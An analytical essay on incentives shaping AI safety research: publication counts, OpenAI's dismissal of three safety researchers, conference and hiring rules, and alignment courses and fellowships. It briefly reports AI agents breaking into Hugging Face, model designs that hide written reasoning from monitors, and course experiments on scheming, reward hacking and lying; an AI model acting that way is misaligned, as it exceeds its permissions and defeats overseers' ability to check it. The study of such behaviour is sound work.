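Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies severely neglect the risks of AI in use, since only 4% of the companies' papers touched on these and a few similar subjects. The universities' share was barely higher, at 6%. The companies wrote much less often than the universities about medicine and misinformation, but the two groups wrote about persuasion and flattery at almost the same low rate, and neither produced a paper on addiction to chatbots or emotional relationships with them. The companies wrote about accuracy twice as often. This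 makes commercial sense, because customers may stop paying for a chatbot that invents facts, whereas a paper on how the chatbot helps spread false news is mainly useful to the company's critics.

The keywords are imprecise, though, since only 26% of the medical papers and 18% of the financial ones were safety research. A company's low rate may mean that it wrote little about hospitals, not that it ignored the dangers of using its models there.

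Strauss and colleagues offer two explanations for the companies' choices. The first is commercial, since evidence of harm from a product invites lawsuits and regulation, which gives a company reason not to publish it. The second is that much alignment research grew out of worry about existential risk, which leads people to look for danger in the model itself rather than in how a business uses it. This would be a selection effect if people with this worry sought out these jobs. Alignment training also makes chatbots follow instructions better, and therefore sell better, so either safety concerns or commercial interest could lead to the same paper, and publication counts can't distinguish between them.

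Company and university researchers both mostly tested models before release. By rough estimates from two language models, only 15% to 35% of the papers on testing dealt substantively with systems in use, and the share was similar in each group. Academics lack data on these systems, while companies have it but may prefer not to publish it, so the gap could have different causes in each group. Strauss and colleagues want companies to give outside researchers structured access to the data. They work for the AI Disclosures Project, which may make them inclined to blame secrecy, but access would at least show whether academics would use the data.

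### Unpublished work and the January 2026 count

The 17% also depends on what companies don't publish. Suppose a company completes ten safety projects and 90 others. If it publishes everything, safety is 10% of its published output. If it keeps half of the other projects secret, the share rises to 10 out of 55, or 18%, without anyone changing topic. If the companies that Strauss and colleagues studied withheld enough other work for about 560 papers over the five years, and no safety work, then safety was 12% of their total output, the same as the universities' share. Withholding that much, a little over a third of what they published, is quite plausible for businesses guarding their methods.

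For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) collected 59 research posts from OpenAI's website, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, and had a language model classify them by title as safety, capabilities or other work. The safety share was falling at Anthropic, rising at OpenAI and perhaps rising slightly at DeepMind. This surprised Finke, who had expected Anthropic to look much better than OpenAI.

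Finke warned that the count may accurately measure something only loosely related to what people want to know. It weights every publication equally, although a post on a company's front page and an entry in an index of papers can represent very different amounts of work. The numbers are also small. OpenAI's 59 posts cover ten years, or about six a year, so moving one post to another category would change a category's share in a typical year by about 17 percentage points.

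Readers of a forum copy of *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* found further problems with its count. One pointed out that it had missed a separate alignment blog, the only place where many of Anthropic's safety posts appear. Another objected that companies rarely publish research that improves their leading models, and that DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to chatbots, which lowers its safety share. Finke agreed that the count needed a second version. Records of staff time and computing power would be far better evidence than publications, but only the companies have them. Finke also reports second-hand that safety researchers at DeepMind have complained about the difficulty of getting resources or permission to publish. A count of papers misses this kind of influence.

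Company researchers rely less on academic credit than academics do, so they should do more safety work if the need for that credit is the main thing keeping researchers away from it. The published figures are weak evidence that they do. But companies also need their products to work as intended, and some of their staff joined because they were worried about AI, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference is due to academic credit.

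### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation of a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

OpenAI's research leaders defended the firing of three safety researchers, saying that an internal investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). They also said there had been a breach of trust beyond anything the three had described in a public letter, but didn't say what it was. They denied that OpenAI has ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

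The fullest account from both sides is a *Wall Street Journal* report, republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. OpenAI suspected the three researchers it dismissed of leaking details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety organisation Redwood Research. Security staff examined their phones and found that some had used disappearing messages on Signal, which OpenAI had not approved for this purpose. The company said this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. All three deny sharing confidential information, and Greenblatt denies giving any to reporters.

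Korbak was told that the problem was unsanctioned contact with a third party. Balesni says, in a post quoted in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), that the stated reason was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. OpenAI's stated reason in Wang's case was that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove that access nearly a year earlier, and that she reported opening a sensitive message by mistake. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the access itself wasn't the problem.

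The three had also been arguing inside OpenAI about models' written reasoning, which people read to catch misbehavior. New designs might let a model reason for longer while writing down less of its reasoning. Balesni and others had proposed that companies agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't see.

It is hard to discuss the safety of such a design with outsiders without describing the design, which is among the things an AI company most wants to hide from competitors. Anthropic's agreement to give METR staff access similar to an employee's also excludes model architectures. Oversight and commercial secrecy conflict here whichever account of the dismissals is true.

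The dismissals can affect other staff even if OpenAI had good grounds for all three. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise concerns. If they can't tell which conversations are allowed, it is safer to have fewer of them. The letter asked the company to set out how employees may work with outside safety groups. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations, according to the blogger thezvi's collection of reactions, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

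None of this establishes that AI companies generally punish safety work. Showing that would require a comparison with other employees who broke the same rules. The dismissed researchers' account would be much stronger if capabilities researchers had sent outsiders disappearing messages about model designs and kept their jobs, while OpenAI's would be much stronger if it had dismissed them too. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* describes an earlier case from 2024 involving two people who had worked on a safety team, but adding up similar cases isn't enough either, because the dismissal of a safety researcher is more likely to make the news than that of an unknown engineer.

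There is some evidence on the other side. By Wang's count, 1,386 people signed a petition asking the US government to slow frontier AI development, perhaps 8% to 10% of the staff of the leading companies, and there have been no reports of mass dismissals among them. The dispute, however, was about discussing internal research with an outsider, which is riskier than signing a petition. The dispute is also weak evidence of how people choose topics, since OpenAI had hired the three to work on safety and itself publishes research on monitoring.

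### Staying at a company or leaving

On 8 October, the day the three published their letter, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, called on safety-minded staff to leave the leading companies. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he argues that safety work there isn't slowing a dangerous race enough and sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He accepts that there are real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that outsiders don't have.

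Bengio also uses the essay to recruit for LawZero, a non-profit he founded to build safer AI. He writes that it lacks time and people like the essay's readers. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work. This doesn't make his argument wrong, but a reader deciding whether to resign should know that one of the alternatives is his own organisation.

Joe Benton, who managed Anthropic's scalable oversight team before leaving for METR in August, says in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety because falling behind would hurt it too much. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) describes employees urging executives to pause development while OpenAI and Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public and worried about Chinese rivals. These people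 are well informed, but those who resign over safety are not a random sample of safety staff, because staff who think their employer spends enough on safety have little reason to say so publicly.

Bengio writes that for years he played down colleagues' warnings because he wanted to keep doing work he enjoyed. He spent most of that time at a university and didn't need a company's permission to change topic. If he remembers this accurately, attachment to a line of research can keep someone from working on safety even with little pressure from an employer, and removing commercial pressure wouldn't necessarily change that.

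A researcher who moves from Anthropic to METR still works on safety, so such a move mainly changes where the work happens and who controls it. The company may hire a replacement who is less worried about safety, or it may not hire one. The researcher loses daily access to the company's models, and how much that matters depends on what companies let outsiders see.

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, including METR and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Apollo plans to publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI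 formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

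## What happened when conferences and journals changed their rules

If researchers choose their work partly for the credit it earns, changing what earns credit should change what they work on. The main conferences have changed their rules several times since 2020, which gives some chance to test this. However, the organisers rarely designed these changes as experiments, so anyone studying the effects usually has to find a comparison afterwards.

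### The NeurIPS impact statement

In 2020 NeurIPS began requiring authors to include a section on the broader impact of their work, covering good and bad consequences for society. The section didn't count towards the page limit, and authors could write that it wasn't applicable if their work was very theoretical. Reviewers could also refer a paper to a team of ethics experts.

The NeurIPS organisers were unclear about whether a poor broader impact statement could get a paper rejected. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) points out that the conference's FAQ ruled out rejecting a paper solely because of its statement, while its call for papers allowed rejection on ethical grounds. About 9% of submissions arrived without a statement, and their authors had to add one only if NeurIPS accepted the paper.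 Researchers therefore risked very little by writing a careless statement.

Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The statements averaged 169 words, or about seven sentences, and ranged from "Not applicable" to 4,337 words. They judged that 185 papers (10%) had effectively opted out. This count includes 45 of the 74 statements they found ambiguous, and counting none or all of the 74 would only move the figure to 7% or 11%. The opt-out rate was 2% in applications and 25% in theory, so three-quarters of the theory papers included some discussion even though they could have skipped it.

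Authors wrote more about benefits than harms. Words similar to "positive" appeared 4.6 times per statement on average, compared with 3.6 for "negative", and words for strengths appeared about twice as often as words for limitations. Word counts are a crude measure, since an author can describe a benefit to hospitals without using any of the listed words. Ashurst and colleagues also cite a survey of 50 researchers, most of whom had submitted to the conference. The vast majority had spent less than two hours on the statement, and just under half less than one.

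Nanayakkara and colleagues read 300 randomly chosen statements to find out what authors wrote about. One of the three researchers sorted passages into themes and regularly discussed them with the other two. Efficiency came up in 30% of statements, bias in 24%, robustness and reliability in 21%, privacy in 19% and jobs in 6%. Some authors presented efficiency as a benefit in itself, without explaining who would gain from it. Efficiency was also among the most common values in the highly cited papers that Birhane and colleagues had read, so these authors were using a section about society to make points they might have made anyway.

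The rule still changed what authors wrote. Almost none of those highly cited papers, all published before the rule, mentioned possible harm. Of the 2020 statements, 80% contained at least one word similar in meaning to "negative". The samples and methods differ, and some authors used such a word only to deny any harm, but the gap is too wide for these factors alone to explain it.

### Whether authors chose different problems

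A statement that authors write just before a deadline can't affect the choice of the project it describes. Nanayakkara and colleagues concluded that most authors had probably written their statements late, because the statements described the effects of finished work. Many projects were already well advanced when NeurIPS announced the requirement. At best, writing a statement could have influenced what researchers did next, and in 2021 it was too early to tell whether it had. Nanayakkara and colleagues suggested interviewing researchers and checking whether the concerns in one year's statements turned up in research from the following years.

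The longest statement shows how hard it is to detect such an influence. It appeared in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail. Some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on this analysis. OpenAI went on to train much larger models and to develop the training on human preferences described earlier, but it could have done either without the statement.

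Safety papers have made up a similar share of papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, although ICML and ICLR didn't impose the same requirement as NeurIPS in 2020. This is only weak evidence that the NeurIPS rule failed to draw many researchers into safety, because many researchers submit to all three conferences, and a change in their interests would soon show up at all of them. The numbers were also too small to distinguish a modest effect from chance. At the 2020 share of 0.7%, only about 13 of the 1,898 NeurIPS papers would have been safety papers.

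Even a successful rule might have had little effect on alignment, because it covered effects on society in general. The word "safety" appeared 202 times in the statements, so at most 11% of them used it. Authors who took the exercise seriously could reasonably have moved into privacy or fairness rather than alignment.

NeurIPS dropped the separate section after one year. The 2021 organisers said that authors wanted more guidance and more flexibility, and introduced a checklist that included a question on whether authors had discussed potential negative impacts. Any such discussion now counted towards the page limit. NeurIPS allowed an extra page to make room for it, but authors could use that page for more results. The change made the effect harder to study, because researchers could no longer extract one labelled section from every paper.

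Ashurst and colleagues think one year was too short to judge the idea, since authors had little guidance and few examples. They also conclude that the process encouraged minimal effort because authors did not have to meet a standard of quality. Other conferences copied parts of the process. In 2022, CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, strongly encouraged authors to discuss consequences, according to *Atomist or Holist?* (2022). NeurIPS still expects authors to explain the limits of their work and consider its effects on society, as FrenchWeb's *NeurIPS 2026* reports.

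### Stanford's review before funding

Stanford University tried a stricter review, which Michael Bernstein, Margaret Levi and colleagues describe in *ESR: Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (2021). Researchers who applied to a large AI grant programme at the university had to describe the risks their project posed to society and say how they would reduce them. A panel of faculty from several disciplines read each statement and could ask for changes. Researchers couldn't receive the money until they had completed the process.

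The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. The issues it raised most often were harm to minority groups, the involvement of affected people, possible misuse and unrepresentative data. Of the researchers who answered a survey, 58% (95% interval 37% to 77%) said the review had influenced the design of their project, and all respondents were willing to use it again.

This result is more encouraging than anything in the studies of NeurIPS, perhaps because Stanford's researchers wrote their statements before starting the work, someone replied, and a grant depended on the outcome. But the study had no comparison group and relied on the researchers' judgments of their own behaviour. The researchers had also chosen their topics before the review began, so a review could improve a project's design without moving the team to a neglected problem. For example, a panel might persuade a team that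 plans to predict which students will drop out of school to collect data from a wider range of schools, but the team would still be studying dropouts.

A funder could test for larger effects by telling a random half of its applicants about the review several months before they choose a project. If the review affects which topics applicants choose, that half should propose different ones. Such panels would be hard to extend to conferences, because a group of professors can manage to read 41 proposals, but the largest machine learning conferences receive tens of thousands of papers.

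### New categories of paper

Conferences can also change what earns credit by accepting other kinds of work. In 2021, NeurIPS opened a track for datasets and benchmarks, which gave people who make tests their own route to publication. Its *2026 Conference* listing has separate calls for evaluations and datasets, reproducibility, and position papers, which argue for a view about the field instead of reporting a new method. According to FrenchWeb, NeurIPS now also distinguishes several types of contribution, including theory, negative results and exploratory ideas with high potential.

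ICML also publishes position papers, which it asks reviewers to judge differently from other papers. The position track provides roughly the place for critical writing that Lipton and Steinhardt requested in 2018. ICLR's 2025 call listed alignment and safety in one subject area with fairness, privacy and societal considerations. A subject area helps a conference find suitable reviewers, but it doesn't change the criteria they use.

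These categories should make work on specification and oversight less risky. A researcher who spends a year on an oversight method that doesn't work could submit a negative result, where before they might have had nothing to publish. But if hiring committees give such a paper less than full credit, a cautious student will still prefer a problem with a benchmark.

There is little evidence so far that the new categories caused the growth in safety research. The datasets track opened in 2021, but the share of safety papers rose most steeply in 2024, which fits the arrival of chatbots much better. A track for evaluations also rewards people for making tests whether or not they are valid, and many safety benchmarks have turned out to measure general capability.

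Deadlines create a different obstacle, because slow work may not be ready in time. Some journals accept papers all year, and NeurIPS lets authors present some of these papers at the conference, so they can reach a conference audience without having to meet its deadline. NeurIPS (2026) announced 88 such papers for this year's meeting, including 64 from *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. But 88 is less than 2% of the number of papers NeurIPS published in 2025, so most authors still plan their work around the deadline.

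### Judging papers by their ideas

A more ambitious proposal would change what reviewers look for in every paper. In *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (ICML 2026), Jairo Diaz-Rodriguez of York University in Toronto argues that the field over-rewards work that improves benchmark scores without explaining why the method works, and work that proves theorems about idealised systems that may not resemble real ones. Diaz-Rodriguez also criticises a "complexity premium", meaning that reviewers take large models and elaborate mathematics as signs of depth.

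Under this proposal, a paper would start with an idea, a claim about how or why a system behaves as it does, including where the claim should fail. The authors would then work out a signature, a pattern that should appear in a modern model if the idea is right, and design an experiment to look for it. Benchmarks and theorems would remain useful for testing ideas.

One of the examples is mixup, a method that trains a network on blends of two training examples. An image might be 70% cat and 30% dog, with a label in the same proportions. This is meant to make the network behave more simply between the examples it has seen. If it does, the network's output should change at a roughly steady rate as a picture changes gradually from a dog to a cat, and researchers can measure that directly. A higher accuracy score would fit this idea, but also several others.

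This approach could suit oversight research. A researcher might think that people catch more of a model's mistakes when it splits its answer into short steps, because they can check each step separately. If so, the improvement should disappear when the steps are too hard to check. Testing this requires participants and carefully chosen questions, but not a record score or a very large model. Diaz-Rodriguez advises reviewers not to reject a paper mainly because it lacks a record score, and to ask whether the evidence could have contradicted the idea.

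Patterns leave more room for interpretation than scores do, which is the proposal's weakness. Diaz-Rodriguez would accept approximate patterns with some exceptions, since modern models are noisy. An author could therefore decide after seeing the results which irregularities count as exceptions, and declare the idea confirmed. Diaz-Rodriguez does ask for tests in which the pattern should be absent, which would help, and authors could also register their predictions in advance. Reviewers would still have to agree on which ideas are worth testing. The proposal is also less useful for the part of specification that involves choosing between people's interests, because finding a pattern in a model's behaviour doesn't determine whose preferences should count.

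### Rules for a flood of AI-assisted papers

Since 2025, AI has made it much easier to produce papers, and some conferences have had to reconsider what a paper shows about its authors. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions a year in 2025 and 2026. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* warns that people can now use AI to solve important open problems without understanding them or why anyone studies them. It also reports that submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference, rose from 12,000 for 2025 to 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027.

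Such growth could worsen the problems of benchmark culture by leaving reviewers even less time for each paper. But AI could weaken benchmark culture by making small score improvements so easy to achieve that they no longer impress anyone.

For its 2027 meeting, STOC limited each author to five submissions, made submissions public and stopped hiding authors' names from reviewers. Authors and reviewers may use AI if they disclose it. Each submission also needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains the work. The organisers describe these rules as experiments and intend to keep those that work.

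The video is the most direct attempt to reward understanding. Reviewers don't have to watch it, but STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow them to reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits. In *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era*, Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) worry that judging the videos will hurt authors who aren't native English speakers and may strengthen unconscious biases. They add that the five-paper limit could hurt students whose supervisors are involved in many papers.

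STOC's organisers had expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, or perhaps many more without the new rules. The conference lists 1,665, about twice as many as the year before. The rules may still have kept the number down. Two other theory conferences grew by 50% and 66%, but their deadlines came earlier in the year, when AI models were weaker. STOC will tell authors its decisions in February 2027, so nobody yet knows whether the rules led it to choose better papers.

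Limits on papers may matter more in hiring than at conferences, because researchers usually write papers to get jobs. A group of theory faculty has proposed that hiring committees consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 or later, and test the candidate's understanding of them more thoroughly, with suggestions such as a blackboard talk or longer technical interviews. In *How Will We Judge?*, Fortnow (2026) recommends these guidelines and asks why it took AI to make the field put quality ahead of quantity. Committees could still consider any number of older works, so candidates with long records from before July 2026 would keep most of the advantage of having many papers.

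A limit on papers should help problems that take longer, because a researcher loses less by finishing fewer projects. The earlier credit calculation suggests that the limit would have to be strict. In 36 months, the imagined student could make six attempts at the benchmarked problem or three at the oversight problem, which has no benchmark. If a committee counts every paper, the expected credit is 3.6 units for the benchmarked problem and 1.8 for oversight. If it counts only the best three, the figures are 2.8 and 1.8. Oversight earns more only if the committee counts a single paper, which gives 1.3 units for oversight and 1.0 for the benchmarked problem.

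Even then, the student who chose oversight would run a large risk of finishing with no paper. A committee that tested understanding could partly solve this by giving credit for a well-designed attempt that failed, but assessing candidates this way would take time. When Fortnow chaired a department, he asked candidates to upload just one paper, and he isn't sure someone always read it.

Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), written after 32 mathematicians met in October, also calls for academic incentives to change as AI alters the value of different kinds of work. It acknowledges that many of the changes may temporarily mean more work for faculty.

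Some European institutions already limit the number of papers they consider. Huiberts reports in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta* that German and Dutch funding agencies judge applicants on a few chosen publications, and that Britain's national assessment of universities follows the same principle. Every hiring committee Huiberts has served on asked for three papers, though only one or two of the jobs Huiberts applied for did. Researchers could check whether people working under these limits take on longer or less conventional projects than similar people elsewhere. They would need to allow for differences in national funding, and the limits would have less effect on people who hoped to work abroad.

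None of these rules favours alignment over other slow subjects. A candidate with three deep papers on the mathematics of neural networks would benefit as much as one with three on oversight. If the limits work, they will remove a disadvantage of working on slow subjects, but researchers will still need a reason to choose alignment.

### A journal for alignment research

A group of researchers is setting up a journal for alignment research. They plan to begin with foundational work, including the theory of agents, scalable oversight and the theory behind interpretability. They want papers that deserve more careful assessment than a blog post gets but that a machine learning conference would probably reject, for example because they don't improve a score on an accepted benchmark.

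The journal intends to pay its reviewers and publish their names. Each accepted paper would come with a reviewer's summary of its contributions, its limitations and who should read it. The founders hope to eventually publish papers about a month after submission. Philanthropists are paying for the first year.

Paid reviewers should have more time for arguments that are hard to judge, but the journal also has to worry about its reputation. An editor who was asked whether it would publish very speculative philosophy replied that even a slight impression of softness could damage a new journal in a technical field. Even people who set out to publish work that is hard to evaluate may therefore favor easier cases, at least until they have a reputation.

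Alignment researchers also complain about incentives in their own community. Some say that personality and fashion have too much influence on which work gets attention, because much of it appears on online forums that lack the established standards of machine learning. People can gain status by announcing a new research direction, inventing terminology or winning the approval of insiders. They can also use mathematics that looks impressive but leads to no useful conclusion, much as Lipton and Steinhardt found in machine learning papers.

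A serious objection to simply moving researchers away from benchmarks is that an unknown student can prove a record score without anyone's approval, but needs influential people to take a new theory of agency seriously. One reply is that many alignment researchers believe humanity's survival is at stake, so they wouldn't promote weak work just to advance their careers. That belief may make them more honest, but it doesn't help them recognise which of their own ideas are weak. Both the objection and the reply rely on insiders' impressions.

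The journal could reduce these problems by asking reviewers to explain a paper's limitations in public. It could also become another way for insiders to distribute status, and its founders acknowledge that it could create a bottleneck that encourages people to chase status. If most of its authors used to post the same kind of work on forums, the journal will have improved how they publish without changing what anyone studies. There would be better evidence that a new source of credit can redirect attention if many authors had previously worked on benchmarked problems.

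## What graduate courses teach and whether they change research choices

Conferences and journals mostly influence researchers after they have learned what counts as a good research problem. People who blame training for the neglect of alignment want change to start earlier, in the courses students take before they choose a thesis topic. Researchers have documented some of what those courses teach, but have hardly tested whether a course changes what its students go on to study.

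### Ethics, safety and alignment on the syllabus

Universities often teach ethics, safety and alignment under one heading, although they involve different questions. Suppose a bank uses a model to decide who gets a loan. An ethics class might discuss whether the bank should leave such decisions to a machine. A safety class might test whether the model still works in a recession. An alignment class might ask whether the bank and its customers really want the model to optimize for repayment, and how anyone would notice if it did so in a bad way. A student could write an excellent essay on discrimination in lending without writing an objective or checking a model's work.

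Most studies of syllabi have counted ethics content. For *AI Ethics Education in India*, Mittal, Parthasarathy and Joshi (2025) searched the websites of India's 100 top-ranked engineering institutions and found syllabi for 3,395 computing courses. Only 75 of the courses (2.2%) had substantial AI ethics content, and about 45 of those gave it a single session. The most common topic, covered by 42% of the 75, was privacy, law and data governance. Twelve courses covered safety and robustness, and eight covered concerns about generative AI, such as models with the wrong values. At most 20 courses, or 0.6% of the total, therefore covered either topic, though some of the courses on accountability may also have discussed oversight.

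These percentages make the neglect look worse than it is, because many computing courses, such as those on databases, have little to do with AI. A percentage for machine learning courses alone would be more informative. Dougherty (2026), in *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses*, cites an earlier study that found some ethics content in 12% of technical machine learning courses. Mittal and colleagues don't claim their sample is representative, and 92% of the 75 courses were for undergraduates.

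Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen (2026) scanned safety courses in *Beyond Prompting*, a paper for the AI conference AAAI-26. They call the scan "illustrative rather than exhaustive", and their table has only nine entries, three of them Japanese. The university safety courses outside Japan typically explain how models work, move on to robustness, interpretability and alignment, and then have students design tests or propose fixes. The Japanese courses focus more on ethics and general literacy. The scan is not always consistent. For example, the text describes coding projects in a Princeton seminar, but the table lists only readings and talks and rates the seminar's technical practice as limited.

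Tan and colleagues chose courses that teach safety, so their scan can't show how many students take one. Some of these courses may not run every year. In *Teaching*, Hazan lists the Princeton seminar as a previous course, dated autumn 2023. If a seminar depends on one professor's interest, a doctoral student who arrives in the wrong year may never get to take it.

### Required and optional courses

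Dougherty cites two counts of ethics requirements in computing degrees. One found that 33% of 250 programmes required a separate course on computing ethics. The other found that 55% of 100 American bachelor's programmes required some ethics teaching, whether in a separate course or within a technical one. The broader definition probably explains much of the difference. Neither count measures alignment teaching, and a programme could qualify for both by requiring a course on privacy law.

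There seems to be no representative study of what machine learning doctorates require on alignment. The closest studies analyse small samples of related courses. In *A Justice Lens on Fairness and Ethics Courses in Computing Education*, Andrews, Kanubala and colleagues (2025) used a language model to score 24 American syllabi, 18 of them for graduate courses. They found most in public repositories, after an appeal for syllabi brought in very few. *Bridging Technical AI, Societal Impacts, and Workforce Competencies in AI Education* (2026), an early analysis of part of a 16-course collection, examines whether teachers connect social harms to the technical mechanisms behind them, which is close to teaching specification. Neither study can show how many doctoral students never take such a course.

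A course can count towards a requirement without being compulsory, so the published rules of doctoral programmes would help but wouldn't settle the question. Tan and colleagues list Carnegie Mellon's course on trustworthy AI as one for doctoral breadth, which suggests that students can use it to meet a requirement to study several areas, though they could presumably choose another course instead. At Harvard, 14 students said they had taken the university's alignment course for a departmental requirement and 22 as an elective, with some possibly ticking both. The course was new and had more applicants than places, so it can't have been compulsory for a whole department. Transcripts would show which courses students took.

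### Specification and oversight in three courses

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works at OpenAI, taught the university's first AI safety course, CS 2881R, in autumn 2025. According to the syllabus (Barak, 2025), he expected students to already know about empirical loss and gradient descent. Since they had learned how to minimise a loss, the course could cover where the objective came from.

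One of the 13 sessions was on model specifications like OpenAI's Model Spec. In *Learnings from AI safety course so far* (boazbarak, 2025), Barak describes a class exercise in which groups wrote their own specifications, so students had to choose what a model should do. The exercise took much longer than planned and pushed other material out of the session. Barak found the discussion fascinating and thought it might influence future changes to OpenAI's specification.

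The course also addressed specification in a session on scheming and reward hacking, which means getting a high reward without doing what the designer wanted. The suggested experiment was to give models impossible tasks or conflicting objectives and see whether they lied. No session was titled "scalable oversight", but the sessions on deception and interpretability covered related ideas, and the interpretability session included models' written reasoning. Barak calls the course a "tasting menu" and accepts that it can't go deep into any one topic.

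Yevgeny Liokumovich of the University of Toronto is teaching Mathematics for AI Safety, the Fields Institute's *Fields Academy Shared Graduate Course* (2026), this autumn, in person and online, to up to 60 students from several universities. The course devotes one week to scalable oversight. Students learn methods such as debate, in which two models argue opposite sides and a person judges, and breaking a task into parts small enough for the person to check.

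The course covers specification mainly in a week on training language models, which includes learning a reward from people's comparisons. The weekly topics don't include whose comparisons to use or what to do when people disagree. The course instead treats specification as a learning problem, much as critics say the field does. The whole grade depends on a research project, which should ideally make a new contribution. The course ends on 9 December, so it is too early to know what its students will work on.

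The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, released *Introduction to ML Safety* in 2022 as a public course that universities could also teach. It was developed by Dan Hendrycks, whose argument for recruiting machine learning researchers through benchmarks appeared earlier. The course deliberately leaves out areas of safety that don't yet have an empirical machine learning component. It teaches oversight largely as monitoring, with programming assignments on detecting unusual inputs and Trojans (hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off). In the alignment section, students use transparency tools to look for inconsistencies in language models trained to make ethical judgements.

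That restriction makes sense in a course for machine learning researchers, who can start experimenting straight away. Most earlier material had also assumed readers who were unusually open to the idea that AI threatens human survival. But the restriction means the course includes a problem only after somebody has turned it into an experiment, and critics complain that the field as a whole selects problems the same way. The question of whose interests a system should serve would rarely qualify. The course does end with a written assignment that encourages students to judge the arguments about AI safety for themselves.

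### What students reported

Of the 65 students in Barak's course, 44 submitted evaluations, though fewer answered each question (Harvard, 2025). Of the 35 who rated the course, 23 rated it excellent. These ratings don't show that the course changed students' research choices, since students can enjoy a course and then return to the same research.

A more relevant question was whether the course had affected students' plans for future studies or jobs. Of the 32 students who answered, 18 chose "very much so" or "quite a bit", and only one chose "not at all". The other 33 students didn't answer, so the share of the whole class who would have chosen one of the top two answers could be anywhere from 28% to 78%.

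The question also didn't cover how students' plans had changed, so a student could have answered "very much so" because the course had put them off safety research. In the written comments, one student said they had come to see AI safety as the world's most important problem and wanted to work on it. Another, interested in capabilities, concluded that safety research was worth following partly because it can make models better. A student who had believed mainly in interpretability now saw other routes to safety. Interpretability is already the largest safety topic at the main conferences, so a change like this could spread attention more evenly across safety topics without increasing the total. Another student praised the course but hadn't felt inspired to "entirely shift" research interests.

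More promisingly, 23 of 30 students rated the course excellent for pointing to a possible dissertation topic or research laboratory. But they answered at the end of term, before most could have pursued either.

The students were also unusually interested from the start. The staff chose them from 274 people who filled in an interest form, partly using a preliminary assignment. Applicants had to reproduce an experiment in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave more widely. Students willing to do that to get into the class might well have worked on safety without taking it.

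Tan and colleagues evaluated their own seven-week, non-programming course at a Japanese university. For the midterm, teams chose a failure, such as a reward that doesn't capture what its designer wanted, and sketched how they would test for it and reduce the risk. Of the 35 students, 19 answered a survey at the end, and 16 said they had at least somewhat achieved the aim of learning to reason about ethics and safety. Students weren't tested before the course, so it is unclear how well they could already do this. One project later became a workshop paper at ICLR.

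Some studies of ethics teaching have measured students at the start as well. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026), a study of computing students' job searches, cites one in which first-year students improved on their baseline after an ethics module in a technical course. It also reports that 85% of students in a Harvard pilot said an ethics lecture had increased their interest in the issues. These results suggest that short lessons can have some effect on learning and interest, but they don't show whether students change their thesis topics.

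### Where fellowship alumni work

Fellowships provide more intensive training than courses, and their organisers often track participants' careers. MATS, the mentoring programme that led many of the safety papers counted earlier, is the best documented. Its summer 2026 programme lasted 12 weeks and offered a $15,000 stipend and a $12,000 computing budget. When advertising it, MATS said that about 80% of its alumni were working directly on AI safety or security.

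The surveys are less conclusive than that figure. In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 (46%) replied. Of these, 78% were working on alignment, in an organisation or independently, and about 1% on capabilities. If none of those who didn't reply were working on alignment, the true share would be 36%. More importantly, 30% of respondents said they would have taken part without a stipend, which suggests that many were already determined to enter the field. When asked about their publications, 78% said these "possibly" or "probably" wouldn't have happened without MATS, but the published figure doesn't separate the two answers.

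MATS (2026) warns that the 123 respondents to a later survey were probably more engaged and successful than other alumni. When asked how the programme had helped, 32 mentioned better research or technical skills. There were 75 mentions in total of a stronger résumé, professional connections or a mentor's reference. If these answers are right, MATS may work partly by helping people who already want to do safety research get jobs in it. That would change their credentials and access to jobs more than what they want to study.

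In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay examined the profiles of 647 participants and alumni of nine fellowships and estimated that about 80% of alumni were still working in AI safety. He relied on quick, subjective judgements and described the result as a rough indication. He could include only people who listed their fellowship on LinkedIn, and those who left the field may be less likely to do so. He had not found a way to tell how many would have entered the field without a fellowship.

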